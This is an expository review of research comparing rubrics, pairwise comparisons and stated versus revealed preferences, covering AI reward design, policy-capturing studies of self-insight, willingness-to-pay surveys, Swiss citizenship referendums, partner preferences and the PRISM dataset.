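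Developers now often write their standards as rubrics, which list criteria and give each one a weight. An AI judge checks an answer against every criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If an answer meets criteria with weights of 3 and 2 but misses one with a weight of 5, the reward is 0.5. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that scoring two answers with the same rubric also shows which one is better, whereas a comparison doesn't show which criteria the winner met. Rubrics therefore provide more information per judgment, but only about the qualities their writers thought to include.

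In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much rubrics miss. They instructed the AI system Claude to produce excellent, good and intermediate work for 30 legal tasks. Each of 51 practicing lawyers then compared the pieces in pairs on some tasks, and on others scored them with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order of quality 66.9% of the time, and their rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time, with ties counting as half. A comparison took less than two minutes, while a rubric score took nearly five.

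The study's best-known figures, average correlations with the intended order of 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics, make the difference look far larger. They pool about 17 judgments of each pair or piece, which magnifies a modest advantage. The majority of 17 independent judges is right more than 90% of the time if each judge is right 67% of the time, but only about 64% of the time if each is right 54% of the time.

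Length explains much of the remaining difference. The better pieces were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues reversed which piece was longer in 300 further pairs and asked lawyers to judge them. They estimate that about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applies to all the comparisons, removing it would lower the 66.9% to about 56%, close to the figure for rubrics. This adjustment may understate the advantage of comparisons over rubrics, because thoroughness can make legal work longer and length may have influenced the rubric scores too.

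Yang and colleagues also found that, on individual rubric criteria, pieces of different quality received the same points in about three quarters of cases. Different criteria might have distinguished them more often. The lawyers applied other people's rubrics, so the study doesn't show how well they could have stated their own standards.

### Training on rubrics and training on comparisons

Yang and colleagues did not train a system on either kind of judgment, but they cite a 2025 experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues in which training on checklists worked better than training on reward models fitted to preferences. The task was following instructions, which favors checklists because the user has already stated much of what the answer should contain. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), training on human-written rubrics gave better results on every benchmark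 than training on an AI judge's scores. That result doesn't show how rubrics would fare against human comparisons.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They recruited 16 experts to compare pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs. They used most of these choices to train a model that writes a new rubric for each research question. The model earned a reward when its rubric scored the experts' preferred report higher. They then used several kinds of rubric to train the same report-writing system.

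| Source of the rubrics | Experts' choices predicted correctly | Report-writing score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No rubrics and no further training | – | 41.8 |
| General rubrics that people wrote | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5, for each question | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Model that imitates GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
| Model that learned from experts' comparisons | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The general rubrics predicted the experts' choices no better than chance, but they were at a disadvantage because they had to suit every question and because the researchers had kept only the two best reports on each question, which made the differences subtle. GPT-5's rubrics are a fairer comparison because they were also specific to each question. Training on the rubrics learned from comparisons still gave a score almost 6 points higher than training on GPT-5's. The learned rubrics' accuracy in predicting the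 experts' choices was also fairly close to the rate at which the experts agreed with one another, 71.4%.

Some of the gain may reflect the taste of the AI judges that scored the finished reports. The model that learned from comparisons also earned a reward for rubrics that an AI judge considered good. Removing that reward lowered its accuracy at predicting preferences only slightly, to 64.8%, so most of that accuracy came from the experts' choices. But Lv and colleagues did not repeat the report-writing experiment without the reward. They also did not test rubrics written by experts for each question, which would have been expensive, or a system trained directly on the comparisons, like that of Christiano and colleagues. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons can improve a written standard, but not whether training on a good written standard beats ordinary RLHF.

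A rubric can also go out of date during training, as the early comparisons did in Pong. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* reports further gains from comparing answers during training and adding criteria based on those comparisons. This gave scores of 54 to 55% on one benchmark, compared with 48% when the added criteria came from single answers. In *RARE* (2026), five doctoral students blindly compared scripts from two systems, one whose criteria changed during training and one whose criteria stayed fixed. They preferred the first system's script in 38 of 60 pairs and the second's in 13. People who write a standard in advance can't foresee every way an answer might fall short of it, and seeing actual answers helps fill the gaps.

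Showing a judge two answers together may partly replace a rubric. *MENLO* (2025), a study of AI answers in 47 languages, found that rubrics written by people helped AI judges score single answers but made little difference when the judges saw two answers side by side.

Newer methods increasingly combine comparisons with written criteria. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), an AI drafts five candidate rubrics for each pair that people have compared, checks whether each rubric leads to the choice people made, and revises or discards those that don't. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) learns its criteria from about 36,600 comparisons. In these methods people judge and an AI writes the criteria, as in the proposals for an AI to draft a statement of human values. But here a criterion survives if it predicts people's choices, whether or not they would approve of it. For example, a rubric fitted to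 the lawyers' comparisons might well reward length, which few lawyers would accept as a principle of good legal work.

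## Whether people know the weights behind their own choices

A rubric fitted to people's comparisons gives each criterion a weight that those people may never have put into words. Psychologists have recovered such weights from judgments since the 1950s, using a method called policy capturing. They collect many judgments from one person, estimate how much each attribute influenced those judgments, and treat the resulting weights as the person's policy. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace much of this work to Hammond's studies of how clinicians use information. Researchers can also ask people to state their weights, and measure self-insight by how closely the stated weights match the captured ones.

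### How policy capturing works

Suppose a person rates eight apartments from 0 to 100. The apartments cover every combination of large or small, quiet or noisy, and good or poor kitchen.

| Size | Noise | Kitchen | Person's rating | Formula's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Noisy | Poor | 22 | 20 |
| Small | Quiet | Poor | 28 | 30 |
| Small | Noisy | Good | 27 | 25 |
| Small | Quiet | Good | 33 | 35 |
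| Large | Noisy | Poor | 53 | 55 |
| Large | Quiet | Poor | 67 | 65 |
| Large | Noisy | Good | 58 | 60 |
| Large | Quiet | Good | 72 | 70 |

The large apartments average 62.5 and the small ones 27.5, so size is worth 35 points. The same subtraction gives 10 points for quiet and 5 for a good kitchen. A formula that starts at 20 and adds these points comes within 2 points of every rating. Scaled to add up to 100, the captured weights are 70 for size, 20 for quiet and 10 for the kitchen. When there are more attributes and the cases don't cover every combination, researchers use regression to find the weights.

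Now suppose the person divides 100 points among the three attributes by how much each one mattered. If they answer 40, 30 and 30, their stated weights correlate at 0.99 with the captured ones, even though they gave size little more than half its actual share. This is because a correlation reflects which weights are higher and lower but not how widely they are spread. If they answer 30, 30 and 40, the correlation drops to −0.63. With so few attributes, a small change in the answer can change the correlation a lot, so it helps to also check how accurately the stated weights predict the person's judgments.

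### Evidence that people misreport their weights

For decades, most researchers concluded that self-insight is poor. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) reviews this work and disputes the conclusion. It begins with a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who found "serious discrepancies" between the weights people stated and those captured from their judgments. People tended to overrate minor attributes and underrate the few that mattered most. A year later, Slovic and colleagues reported a correlation of only 0.34 between stated and captured weights for 13 professional stockbrokers who had judged stocks on eight kinds of information.

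Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, collects many similar results. In a 1970 study, 98% of students assessing nations said they had used all four kinds of information, but only 26% had. In 1975, Cook and Stewart compared seven ways of asking people for their weights, such as dividing 100 points among attributes or comparing them in pairs. The method made little difference, but the number of attributes mattered. With three attributes, the stated weights explained 72 to 76% of the variation in people's judgments, almost as much as the captured weights (79 to 83%), which the researchers had fitted to those same judgments. With seven, the stated weights explained 49 to 58% and the captured weights 67 to 76%. The fitting gave the captured weights an advantage, which grows with the number of attributes.

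Harries also studied British family doctors, who judged how likely they were to prescribe various drugs to hypothetical patients. On average, only four of the 12 or 13 facts about each patient influenced a doctor's decisions, but the doctors rated several others as important. Still, their stated weights correlated with the weights inferred from their decisions at roughly 0.65 to 0.7 on the two main tasks, about twice the correlation for the stockbrokers.

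The best-known argument for poor self-insight came from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977. In one of their experiments, people chose among four identical products, such as pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the one on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices with general theories about what makes someone like a product, and that an outside observer could usually explain those choices just as well. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they did not make, raise similar doubts about self-insight.

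Newell and Shanks consider the stocking experiment weak evidence and repeat an objection that other psychologists raised in 1978. People usually looked at the products from left to right. If they switched to the next pair whenever it seemed no worse than the last, they would end up with the pair on the right. They would be correct to say they had judged quality, because position affected their choice only through the order in which they looked. The researchers would have had to ask people about these comparisons to show that they were unaware of how they had chosen.

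### When the fault lies in the measurement

The studies of weights have their own problems. Someone who has made a hundred judgments usually states their weights only once, at the end, whereas the regression draws on all hundred, so chance errors largely cancel out in the regression but not in the single statement. People may also say how important an attribute is in general instead of how much it influenced the judgments they just made, which is what the researchers meant to ask.

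The choice of cases can also make people's accounts of their own weights look less accurate than they are. Researchers often vary the attributes independently to separate their effects. Newell and Shanks give the example of a doctor who uses excess weight and high blood pressure interchangeably, because patients who have one often have the other. If the two are unrelated in the invented patients, the doctor may rely on excess weight in some cases and blood pressure in others. The regression will give each factor a moderate weight, but the doctor may reasonably call both very important.

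The regression can also miss real weights. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, tested this on a formula that used seven attributes to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. When he analyzed the formula's predictions the way researchers analyze human judgments, the regression detected only five of the seven. A person who used all seven and said so would have appeared to exaggerate how many attributes they used.

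Policies that don't consist of weights are even harder to report by dividing 100 points. For example, a person might reject every apartment above a certain rent and only then compare sizes, a rule that no division of points can describe. In a 2000 study by Ikomi and Guion, 19 flight instructors described their policies in structured interviews, and for 12 of them the described policy predicted their judgments better than the captured weights did. That split could easily be due to chance, however, and in the earlier studies that Harries reviews, rules people described in interviews or questionnaires consistently fitted their judgments worse than a regression did.

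### Recognizing one's own policy

People might know their policy but be unable to turn it into numbers. Reilly and Doherty tested this in 1989 and 1992 by asking students to pick out their own policy from among other students' policies, so that they could recognize it without having to state it. In the earlier study, 40 students assessed jobs described by 19 attributes. In the later study, *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), 77 students judged 100 possible roommates. They were split into four groups, which saw either 6 or 12 attributes. The attributes varied independently for two of the groups and went together as they do in real life for the other two.

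In both studies, students picked out their captured policy far more often than chance would predict. The groups in the roommate study had 18 to 21 members, so a single blind guess among that many policies would be right only about 5% of the time. Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight", although the usual correlations between stated and captured weights in the same studies were only poor to moderate.

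The roommate study also allows a fairly direct comparison of judging and stating. Reilly and Doherty checked whether the weights a student stated could identify that student's captured policy, counting a success if the captured policy was the closest or second closest match to the stated weights. The stated weights succeeded more often than chance only in the group with 12 independent attributes. In the group with 12 realistic attributes, they did not reliably identify the right policies, but the students themselves recognized them well. This suggests that the students knew something about their policies that their stated weights did not convey, although with about 20 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest success rate for the stated weights.

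Reilly and Doherty also fitted weights to some of a student's judgments and tested how well they predicted the rest. These captured weights predicted the remaining judgments better than the student's stated weights did in almost every case. But the test uses the student's own later judgments as the standard, which favors judging over stating, as it did in the experiment with email addresses.

Harries repeated the recognition test with 32 of the family doctors, on average ten months after they had made their decisions. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of captured weights, one of which was their own, and picked the three they thought most likely to be theirs. They then did the same with charts of the weights that they and other doctors had stated. A doctor who guessed would include their own chart in the three picks 25% of the time.

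For cholesterol-lowering drugs, 17 of 30 doctors recognized their captured policy and 18 of 30 recognized their stated one. For migraine-prevention drugs, 12 of 30 recognized each. Averaged across the two kinds of drug, 48% recognized their captured policy and 50% their stated one. After correcting for guessing, only about a third of the doctors recognized either policy.

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), the published version of the study, reports as a main result that the doctors recognized their stated policies no more easily than their captured ones, which they had never seen. In the roommate study, however, students in three of the four groups recognized their stated policies more easily. Some students in these experiments remembered particular numbers they had given, which would have been much harder for the doctors, who saw bar charts ten months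 later. The doctors' result also depends on how it is scored. For the cholesterol drugs, 12 doctors ranked their stated policy first and only 7 ranked their captured policy first, while guessing would put each policy first for 2 or 3 doctors. With so few doctors, the test could have missed a real difference.

Recognition doesn't prove self-insight either. A doctor may pick the chart that looks most like standard medical advice, which will be the right choice if their own policy is conventional. Consistent with this, doctors who recognized their stated policies had policies that were more like the other charts on display than the policies of doctors who failed, although similar charts should have made the task harder. Doctors who recognized their captured policies had been only slightly better at stating their weights than those who didn't, and the difference could be due to chance.

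In another experiment, thirty of the doctors made the cholesterol decisions again, but this time chose which facts to see about each patient. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports that the importance they had given each fact resembled how often they looked at it, not how much it influenced their decisions. A doctor might always check whether a patient has a family history of heart disease, remember checking, and rate it as important, even if the answer rarely changes the prescription. That would explain why people report using so many attributes, and would suggest that their statements are informative about what they attend to.

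### Models that outperform the judge

So far the standard has been a person's own judgments, but when those judgments are predictions, such as diagnoses, researchers can also compare them with what turned out to be true. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg did this with clinical psychologists who had used personality tests to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Linear formulas fitted to the psychologists' own judgments were on average slightly more accurate than the psychologists. A 2008 meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, covering about five decades of research, also found that such formulas are usually more accurate.

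A formula built only from a psychologist's judgments can be more accurate than the psychologist because it applies the same weights every time. A psychologist who is tired, or has just seen a striking case, may judge the same test results differently on two occasions.

An equation from the 1960s shows when this helps. If accuracy is the correlation between judgments and outcomes, then

accuracy of the judge = J × E × G + C × √((1 − J²)(1 − E²)).

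J is the correlation between the person's judgments and the linear formula fitted to them. E is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for predicting them. G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas, and C is the correlation between what the two formulas miss. The accuracy of the formula fitted to the person's judgments is E × G.

Suppose that J and E are both 0.8, G is 0.7 and C is zero. The judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.45, and the formula's is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The judge loses accuracy because J is below 1, and gains nothing from departing from the formula. If those departures reflected real knowledge, such as a telling remark by the patient, C would be above zero. Here C would have to exceed about 0.31 for the judge to do better than the formula.

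Many noisy judgments can therefore be used to infer a better policy than any single judgment could. That supports learning from many judgments, but it doesn't show that the judge's exact weights are worth recovering. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported that formulas with equal or even random weights also tended to outperform human judges, as long as each attribute counted in the right direction. Much of the advantage must then come from applying any sensible formula consistently. If so, someone who can list the relevant attributes and say which way each one counts has stated most of what a good formula needs.

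The lesson is harder to apply to preferences, because no outcome shows whether a departure from the formula was a mistake. In the apartment example, quiet added 14 points to the person's rating of a large apartment but only 6 to their rating of a small one. They may really care more about quiet when they have more space, even though the ratings differ from the formula by only 2 points, which looks like noise. A formula that adds up the attributes would leave out this preference, and someone asked to approve the weights 70, 20 and 10 would have no way of noticing.

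### Newer evidence of good self-insight

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the older studies made self-insight look worse than it is. Those studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. They also relied mostly on small samples of undergraduates, whose choices had no consequences.

Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of them, participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent or two movies, each described in a table of nine attributes. The homes were hypothetical, but participants in the movie study had to watch the trailer for one of the movies they chose. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

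The researchers then fitted several models to each person's choices. Besides weighing and adding, the models allowed for three shortcuts: deciding on one attribute alone, giving equal weight to every attribute considered, or noting which option was better on each attribute but not by how much. Of the participants, 60% used at least one of these shortcuts, so the older assumption would have been wrong about most of them.

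Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each shortcut. In the other two studies, observers saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights and shortcuts. Only the observers earned more money for more accurate answers.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Movies |
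|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Same, for each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Average correlation for observers | 0.63 | – | 0.32 |
| Right about all three shortcuts (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These correlations are much higher than the stockbrokers' 0.34, and higher than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, whose average forecast was a correlation of 0.44. Only three forecast 0.80 or higher, and senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average of 0.32.

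Because a correlation can be high even when the reported weights are too similar to one another, the researchers also measured the gap between reported and fitted weights directly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap was 0.12 to 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for movies, so people got more than the order of the weights right.

The comparison with observers is more direct evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's view. If people only inferred their weights from their choices or from general theories, well-paid observers should have matched them. But for homes, people's reports of their own weights explained about twice as much of the variation as the observers' reports did, and for movies, five times as much. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the likely reason, but people may also have drawn on memories of earlier choices that the observers didn't know about. Experience with renting homes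 or watching movies did not make the reports more accurate, which counts somewhat against the memory explanation.

Several features of the task made self-insight easier. About half the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute, so they only had to remember which one. Making 100 similar choices from tables may lead people to use simple rules that are easy to report, and the instruction to pay attention probably also helped. The correlation was lowest for movies, which were the only choices with a consequence. Only 15% of participants used a single attribute to choose them. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than others.

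The researchers gave participants the list of nine attributes, with a scale for each, and described the shortcuts before asking about them. Rating items on a supplied list is closer to judging than to stating. Participants had first described in their own words how they chose, which did test stating, but the paper does not analyze those descriptions. The results therefore suggest that people can often say how much a consideration matters to them once someone has named it, but they do not show how many considerations people would name unaided.

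The older studies also gave people a list, so the list alone cannot explain why self-insight looks better in the newer work. Better models and simpler choices probably each explain part of the difference. A stockbroker who combines eight kinds of financial information may have a harder policy to report than someone who always takes the larger home.

### Whether asking for reasons spoils the judgment

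Even if people can report what influenced them, thinking about it might change their judgment, as it did when students analyzed their reasons for liking strawberry jams. In a second experiment by Wilson and Schooler, having participants evaluate the attributes they had used also lowered their agreement with experts.

Later work suggests that analysis harms judgment only in some cases. Harries cites a 1993 study by Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks in which thinking aloud made people worse at problems solved in a sudden flash, but not at other problems. In *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006), Lagnado and colleagues had people predict outcomes from several clues and rate, after every prediction, how much they had relied on each clue. According to Newell and Shanks, these ratings closely matched the weights inferred from people's predictions, and in an additional experiment, giving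 the ratings did not affect the accuracy of the predictions.

The evidence is weaker for the bolder claim that people should leave complex decisions to unconscious thought. Dijksterhuis and colleagues drew that conclusion in 2006 from a study in which 60% of people picked the best of several cars after a few minutes of distraction, compared with 25% after careful thought. Newell and Shanks object that deliberating under poor conditions might simply have made people's choices worse. To show that unconscious thought helps, an experiment would have to find that people choose better after distraction than after either careful thought or an immediate choice. Newell and Shanks found that few experiments had done so.

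These results may be compatible, because asking people why they like something differs from asking what they relied on. When people look for reasons, they may find ones that sound plausible but played little part in their original reaction, and then adjust their judgment to fit. Rating how much they used each clue doesn't require them to justify anything. But the experiments also used different tasks. Lagnado and colleagues' participants were learning to predict outcomes from distinct clues, whereas the taste of a jam is hard to divide into attributes.

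## When stated and revealed preferences disagree

Studies of self-insight compare people's accounts of their choices with the choices themselves. Other research compares what people say in a survey with what they do when the choice is real. When the two disagree, it is safest to assume that actions show what people truly want if the survey asked them to predict something that researchers could later observe, such as a payment or a vote.

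### Hypothetical and real payments

People asked hypothetically how much they would pay for a product usually name more than people who actually have to pay. Economists call the difference hypothetical bias. To measure it, they need a method that uses real money and gives people no reason to misreport. In one such method, a person names the most they would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the amount named, the person must buy the product at that price. Otherwise they can't buy it.

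Someone who values a mug at $8 does best by naming $8. If they name $5 and the price turns out to be $6, they miss a purchase that would have left them $2 better off. If they name $10 and the price is $9, they have to overpay by $1.

Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 115 comparisons of hypothetical and real payments from 77 studies and reported that the hypothetical amounts were 21% higher on average. Reviews of contingent valuation, a survey method often used to price public goods, report larger gaps. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which draws on 462 observations, finds that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, which covers 159 comparisons, reports that the stated amount is on average 3.2 times the actual payment.

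The 21% figure may be too low even for consumer goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios between hypothetical and real payments, then converted the average back as a natural logarithm. But for two extreme ratios they excluded, about 8.1 and 9.1, they report base-10 logarithms, 0.908 and 0.958. If they used base 10 throughout, the average overstatement would be about 54%.

Their analysis also compares two ways of asking. Direct questions have people name a price or say whether they would accept a given one. Indirect methods have people choose among products, and researchers work out from the choices what each person would pay. Many marketing researchers expect the indirect methods to be more accurate because choosing among products resembles shopping. One textbook that Schmidt and Bijmolt quote calls the results of direct questions "at best useless". Yet the indirect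 methods overstated real payments by more. For everyday goods, the model predicts an overstatement of 9% with direct questions and 19% with choices. For specialty goods, which take more effort to find and compare, it predicts 28% and 40%. (These figures would also rise if the logarithms are in base 10, but the order would stay the same.)

In this comparison, naming a price seems to work somewhat better than judging products. But the comparison is imperfect because it mostly compares different studies and counts some yes-or-no questions about prices as direct. Also, 106 of the 115 real payments came from auctions and similar methods in which people named or bid a price, so the benchmark itself was more like a direct question.

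Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest two reasons choices might mislead. People who make many choices in a row may start with a fairly arbitrary one and then stay consistent with it. They may also notice which product is cheaper without thinking about whether either is worth the money.

### Choice surveys and directly stated importance

The most common indirect method is choice-based conjoint analysis, which works much like policy capturing. People repeatedly choose among products whose attributes include price. They can also choose to buy nothing, which gives the scale a reference point.

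Suppose the features of a camera are worth 50 points to someone, every dollar of its price subtracts 0.2 points, and buying nothing is worth 10 points. The person would then pay up to (50 − 10) / 0.2, or $200. In a survey where no real money is at stake, buying nothing might seem worth only 2 points. The estimate would then rise to $240, although the person weighs the features as before. A survey can therefore get the relative importance of attributes right and still overstate how much people will pay.

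Researchers can also ask people how important each attribute is. *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences* (Srinivasan and Netzer, 2007) introduced a version in which people compare pairs of attributes, and software picks each pair to learn as much as possible from the answer. In a study of digital cameras with 12 attributes, this method was 35 to 52% better at predicting people's top choices than its rivals, which included two conjoint methods and the traditional way of asking about importance. The study measured choices made within it rather than purchases, and Srinivasan and Netzer were testing their own method. Still, the result is evidence against the view that people can't report what matters to them. The improvement over traditional questions also suggests that poor results from asking people directly may come from how the questions are asked.

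Conjoint surveys predict choices more accurately when participants' answers have real consequences. For example, researchers can pick one of a participant's choices at random and hold them to it. Schramm (2025) reviewed experiments on such arrangements in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*. The arrangements raised the accuracy of predicted choices by 12% in data from 12,980 participants, according to *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters*, an announcement from Schramm's university, OVGU. *Predicting new service adoption with conjoint analysis* (2016) reports a stricter test, in which researchers contacted survey participants five months after a new service launched to check whether they had adopted it. Predictions were again more accurate when the survey choices had real consequences.

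### Survey answers and secret ballots

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, origin, education, language skills and integration, then voted by secret ballot. Political scientists know what the leaflets contained, so they can estimate how much each attribute influenced the votes. This makes the referendums an unusually good benchmark for stated preferences.

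*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) reports a 2014 survey of 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities. Participants judged invented applicants who varied in the same ways. They saw the applicants either one at a time or in pairs, described in a table or a short text. Most participants could accept or reject every applicant, but one group had to choose one from each pair. Students and staff at a university in Zurich also completed this forced-choice version.

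| Survey design | Average difference from the votes, in percentage points | Largest difference | Correlation with rejection votes | Participants who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 | 9 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Two applicants, text | 3 | 15 | 0.29 | 63% |
| One applicant, table | 5 | 19 | 0.29 | 70% |
| One applicant, text | 4 | 17 | 0.26 | 72% |
| Two applicants, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.34 | – |
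| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.13 | – |

The differences are in the estimated effect of each attribute on the chance of rejection. The correlations measure how well those effects predicted the real votes. A correlation of 0.44 is a good result, because even a formula fitted to the votes themselves reached only 0.58.

In the referendums, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The survey that showed two applicants in a table found almost exactly the same penalty. The survey that showed one applicant in a short text, the format closest to the leaflets, found no reliable penalty.

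Hainmueller and colleagues think people paid more attention when they saw two applicants per screen. They point out that fewer people in those groups accepted everyone, which someone might do just to finish quickly. But part of that difference may arise because people in those groups judged 20 applicants over ten screens, while the others judged ten. Someone who rejects a random 5% of applicants has a 60% chance of accepting ten in a row but only a 36% chance of accepting 20. The stronger evidence for the researchers' view is that the penalty for origin was also closer to the real one in the groups that saw two applicants.

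Even the best survey predicted that only about 21% of the actual applicants would be rejected, but 37% were. As with payments, people's answers were a better guide to which attributes mattered than to the overall level of approval. This is a problem for anyone who asks people to approve or reject a single draft, because the result depends on that level.

All these surveys asked for judgments, so the study compares hypothetical judgments with real ones and doesn't test how well people can state their preferences. It also shows why matching real behavior is not always the right standard. The Swiss constitution forbids discrimination by origin, and many voters might reject it in principle even though it influenced their votes. A survey that misses the penalty fails as a forecast of a referendum, but it may be more reliable than the votes as evidence of what rules people want their municipality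 to follow.

### Stated ideals and attraction

Partner choice is harder to assess, because no payment or ballot settles whether a person wanted the right thing. In surveys, men say they care more about looks than women do, and women say they care more about earning prospects. Eastwick and Finkel (2007), in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, asked 163 students about their ideal partner and ideal speed date before inviting them to a speed-dating event. Over the next month, the students reported on their matches and on other people who interested them.

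The students' stated ideals showed the usual differences between men and women. But across 17 measures of romantic interest, looks and earning prospects had about the same influence on both. An individual student's stated ideals also didn't predict what attracted that student at the event. In an earlier speed-dating study that Eastwick and Finkel cite, the correlations between people's stated preferences and their yes-or-no decisions ranged from 0 to 0.17. University of Texas at Austin's *Review of Research Calls into Question Sex Differences in Face-to-Face Mate Preferences* (2013) describes a later meta-analysis of 95 studies from 15 countries, also led by Eastwick. The meta-analysis also found no difference between men and women in how much looks and earning prospects mattered with partners they had met in person.

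Eastwick and Finkel offer two explanations for why the partners people say they want differ from the ones they choose. One is Nisbett and Wilson's view that people report a general theory of what makes someone attractive. The other is that people state their ideals when calm and choose when they are not. Someone may sincerely tell friends that they want a loyal and reliable partner, then fall for someone exciting and unpredictable. Under the first explanation, their stated preference is a mistake, but under the second, it may describe what would make them happier in the long run. Measuring attraction at a speed-dating event can't distinguish between these explanations.

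Li, Yong and colleagues dispute the finding itself in *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages*, arguing that stated preferences do matter when people first meet. An event could also hide the effect of a preference if the guests are too similar. If they all attend the same university and have fairly similar earning prospects, a student who cares a lot about a partner's earnings will find little difference between them.

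The largest test so far is *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024), which covered 10,358 people in 43 countries. It measured how well a partner or potential partner matched a person's ideals across 35 traits, and how positively the person felt about that partner. A match one standard deviation closer went with feelings 0.19 standard deviations more positive, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in those feelings.

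Even that relationship exists partly because people want many of the same things. Nearly everyone would like a kind partner, so people with kind partners tend to have both a good match and positive feelings, whatever is distinctive about their own ideals. When the researchers controlled for how well the partner matched people's ideals in general, the relationship between personal match and positive feelings fell to 0.11.

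The worldwide study found more predictive power than the speed-dating results suggested, but mainly when it combined many traits. For single traits, which the speed-dating study tested, the average effect was only 0.04. A study of 163 people could easily miss an effect that small, so the two results are compatible.

The effects were similar for people who had reported their ideals before their relationship began. This is evidence against another possible objection, that people adjust their ideals to fit the partner they already have. However, people did misjudge particular traits. Both men and women, especially women, understated how much attractiveness mattered. Women overstated the importance of earning potential, and men understated it.

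### What people say they want from AI

Developers now face the same problem when they ask users what kind of answers they want from an AI system. The main public evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described in a few sentences what they wanted an AI system to do and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then wrote their own prompts and rated answers to each from up to four language models.

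Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 of these answers, which 1,396 participants had rated from 1 to 100. They tested whether people who gave a quality high priority also rewarded it more in their ratings, and they measured each quality in several ways.

One method was to count features of the text, using numbers and capitalized words to measure factuality and phrases that expressed caution to measure safety. By this measure, people's priorities were almost unrelated to their ratings. The average link was 0.08 rating points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

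Another way was to use other participants' opinions of the model that had written the answer. People who said they prioritized a quality, such as creativity, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found especially strong on it, and the average link rose to 0.93. When the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as creativity with safety, the link disappeared.

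So much of the apparent gap between words and ratings could come from poor measures of the qualities. For example, the count of numbers and capitalized words was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer. The better result is also limited because it averages many people's opinions of a whole model, which reveals little about any one answer. Models that people considered strong on one quality also tended to be strong on the others.

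Participants' stated priorities gave almost no information about features that the survey had not mentioned. One of these features, answer length, had the strongest link with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received about 5.6 more points. Some participants raised length unprompted in comments they wrote after a conversation. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The pattern held when Chen and colleagues used only comments written before the ratings they were analyzing.

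This result complicates a simple contrast between judging and stating. People were judging when they rated the importance of seven supplied qualities, and stating when they asked for a shorter answer in their own words. The requests were the better guide to how much length mattered to people, probably because they concerned something specific and came after people had seen real answers. The researchers' software detected only about a fifth of the requests for shorter or longer answers, so it probably missed much of what people had said.

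Neither what people said nor what they rewarded helped much in predicting which of two answers an individual would prefer. A general model without personal information got 65.8% of pairs right. Adding the person's written comments raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and adding their stated priorities made no detectable difference. Adding what they had rewarded in other conversations raised accuracy by at most another 0.13 points. Using a better general model, still without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. People differed in how much they cared about length, but each had about six conversations and rated somewhat inconsistently, so the data were too sparse to estimate any one person's taste.

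### Training on ratings and prompting with a profile

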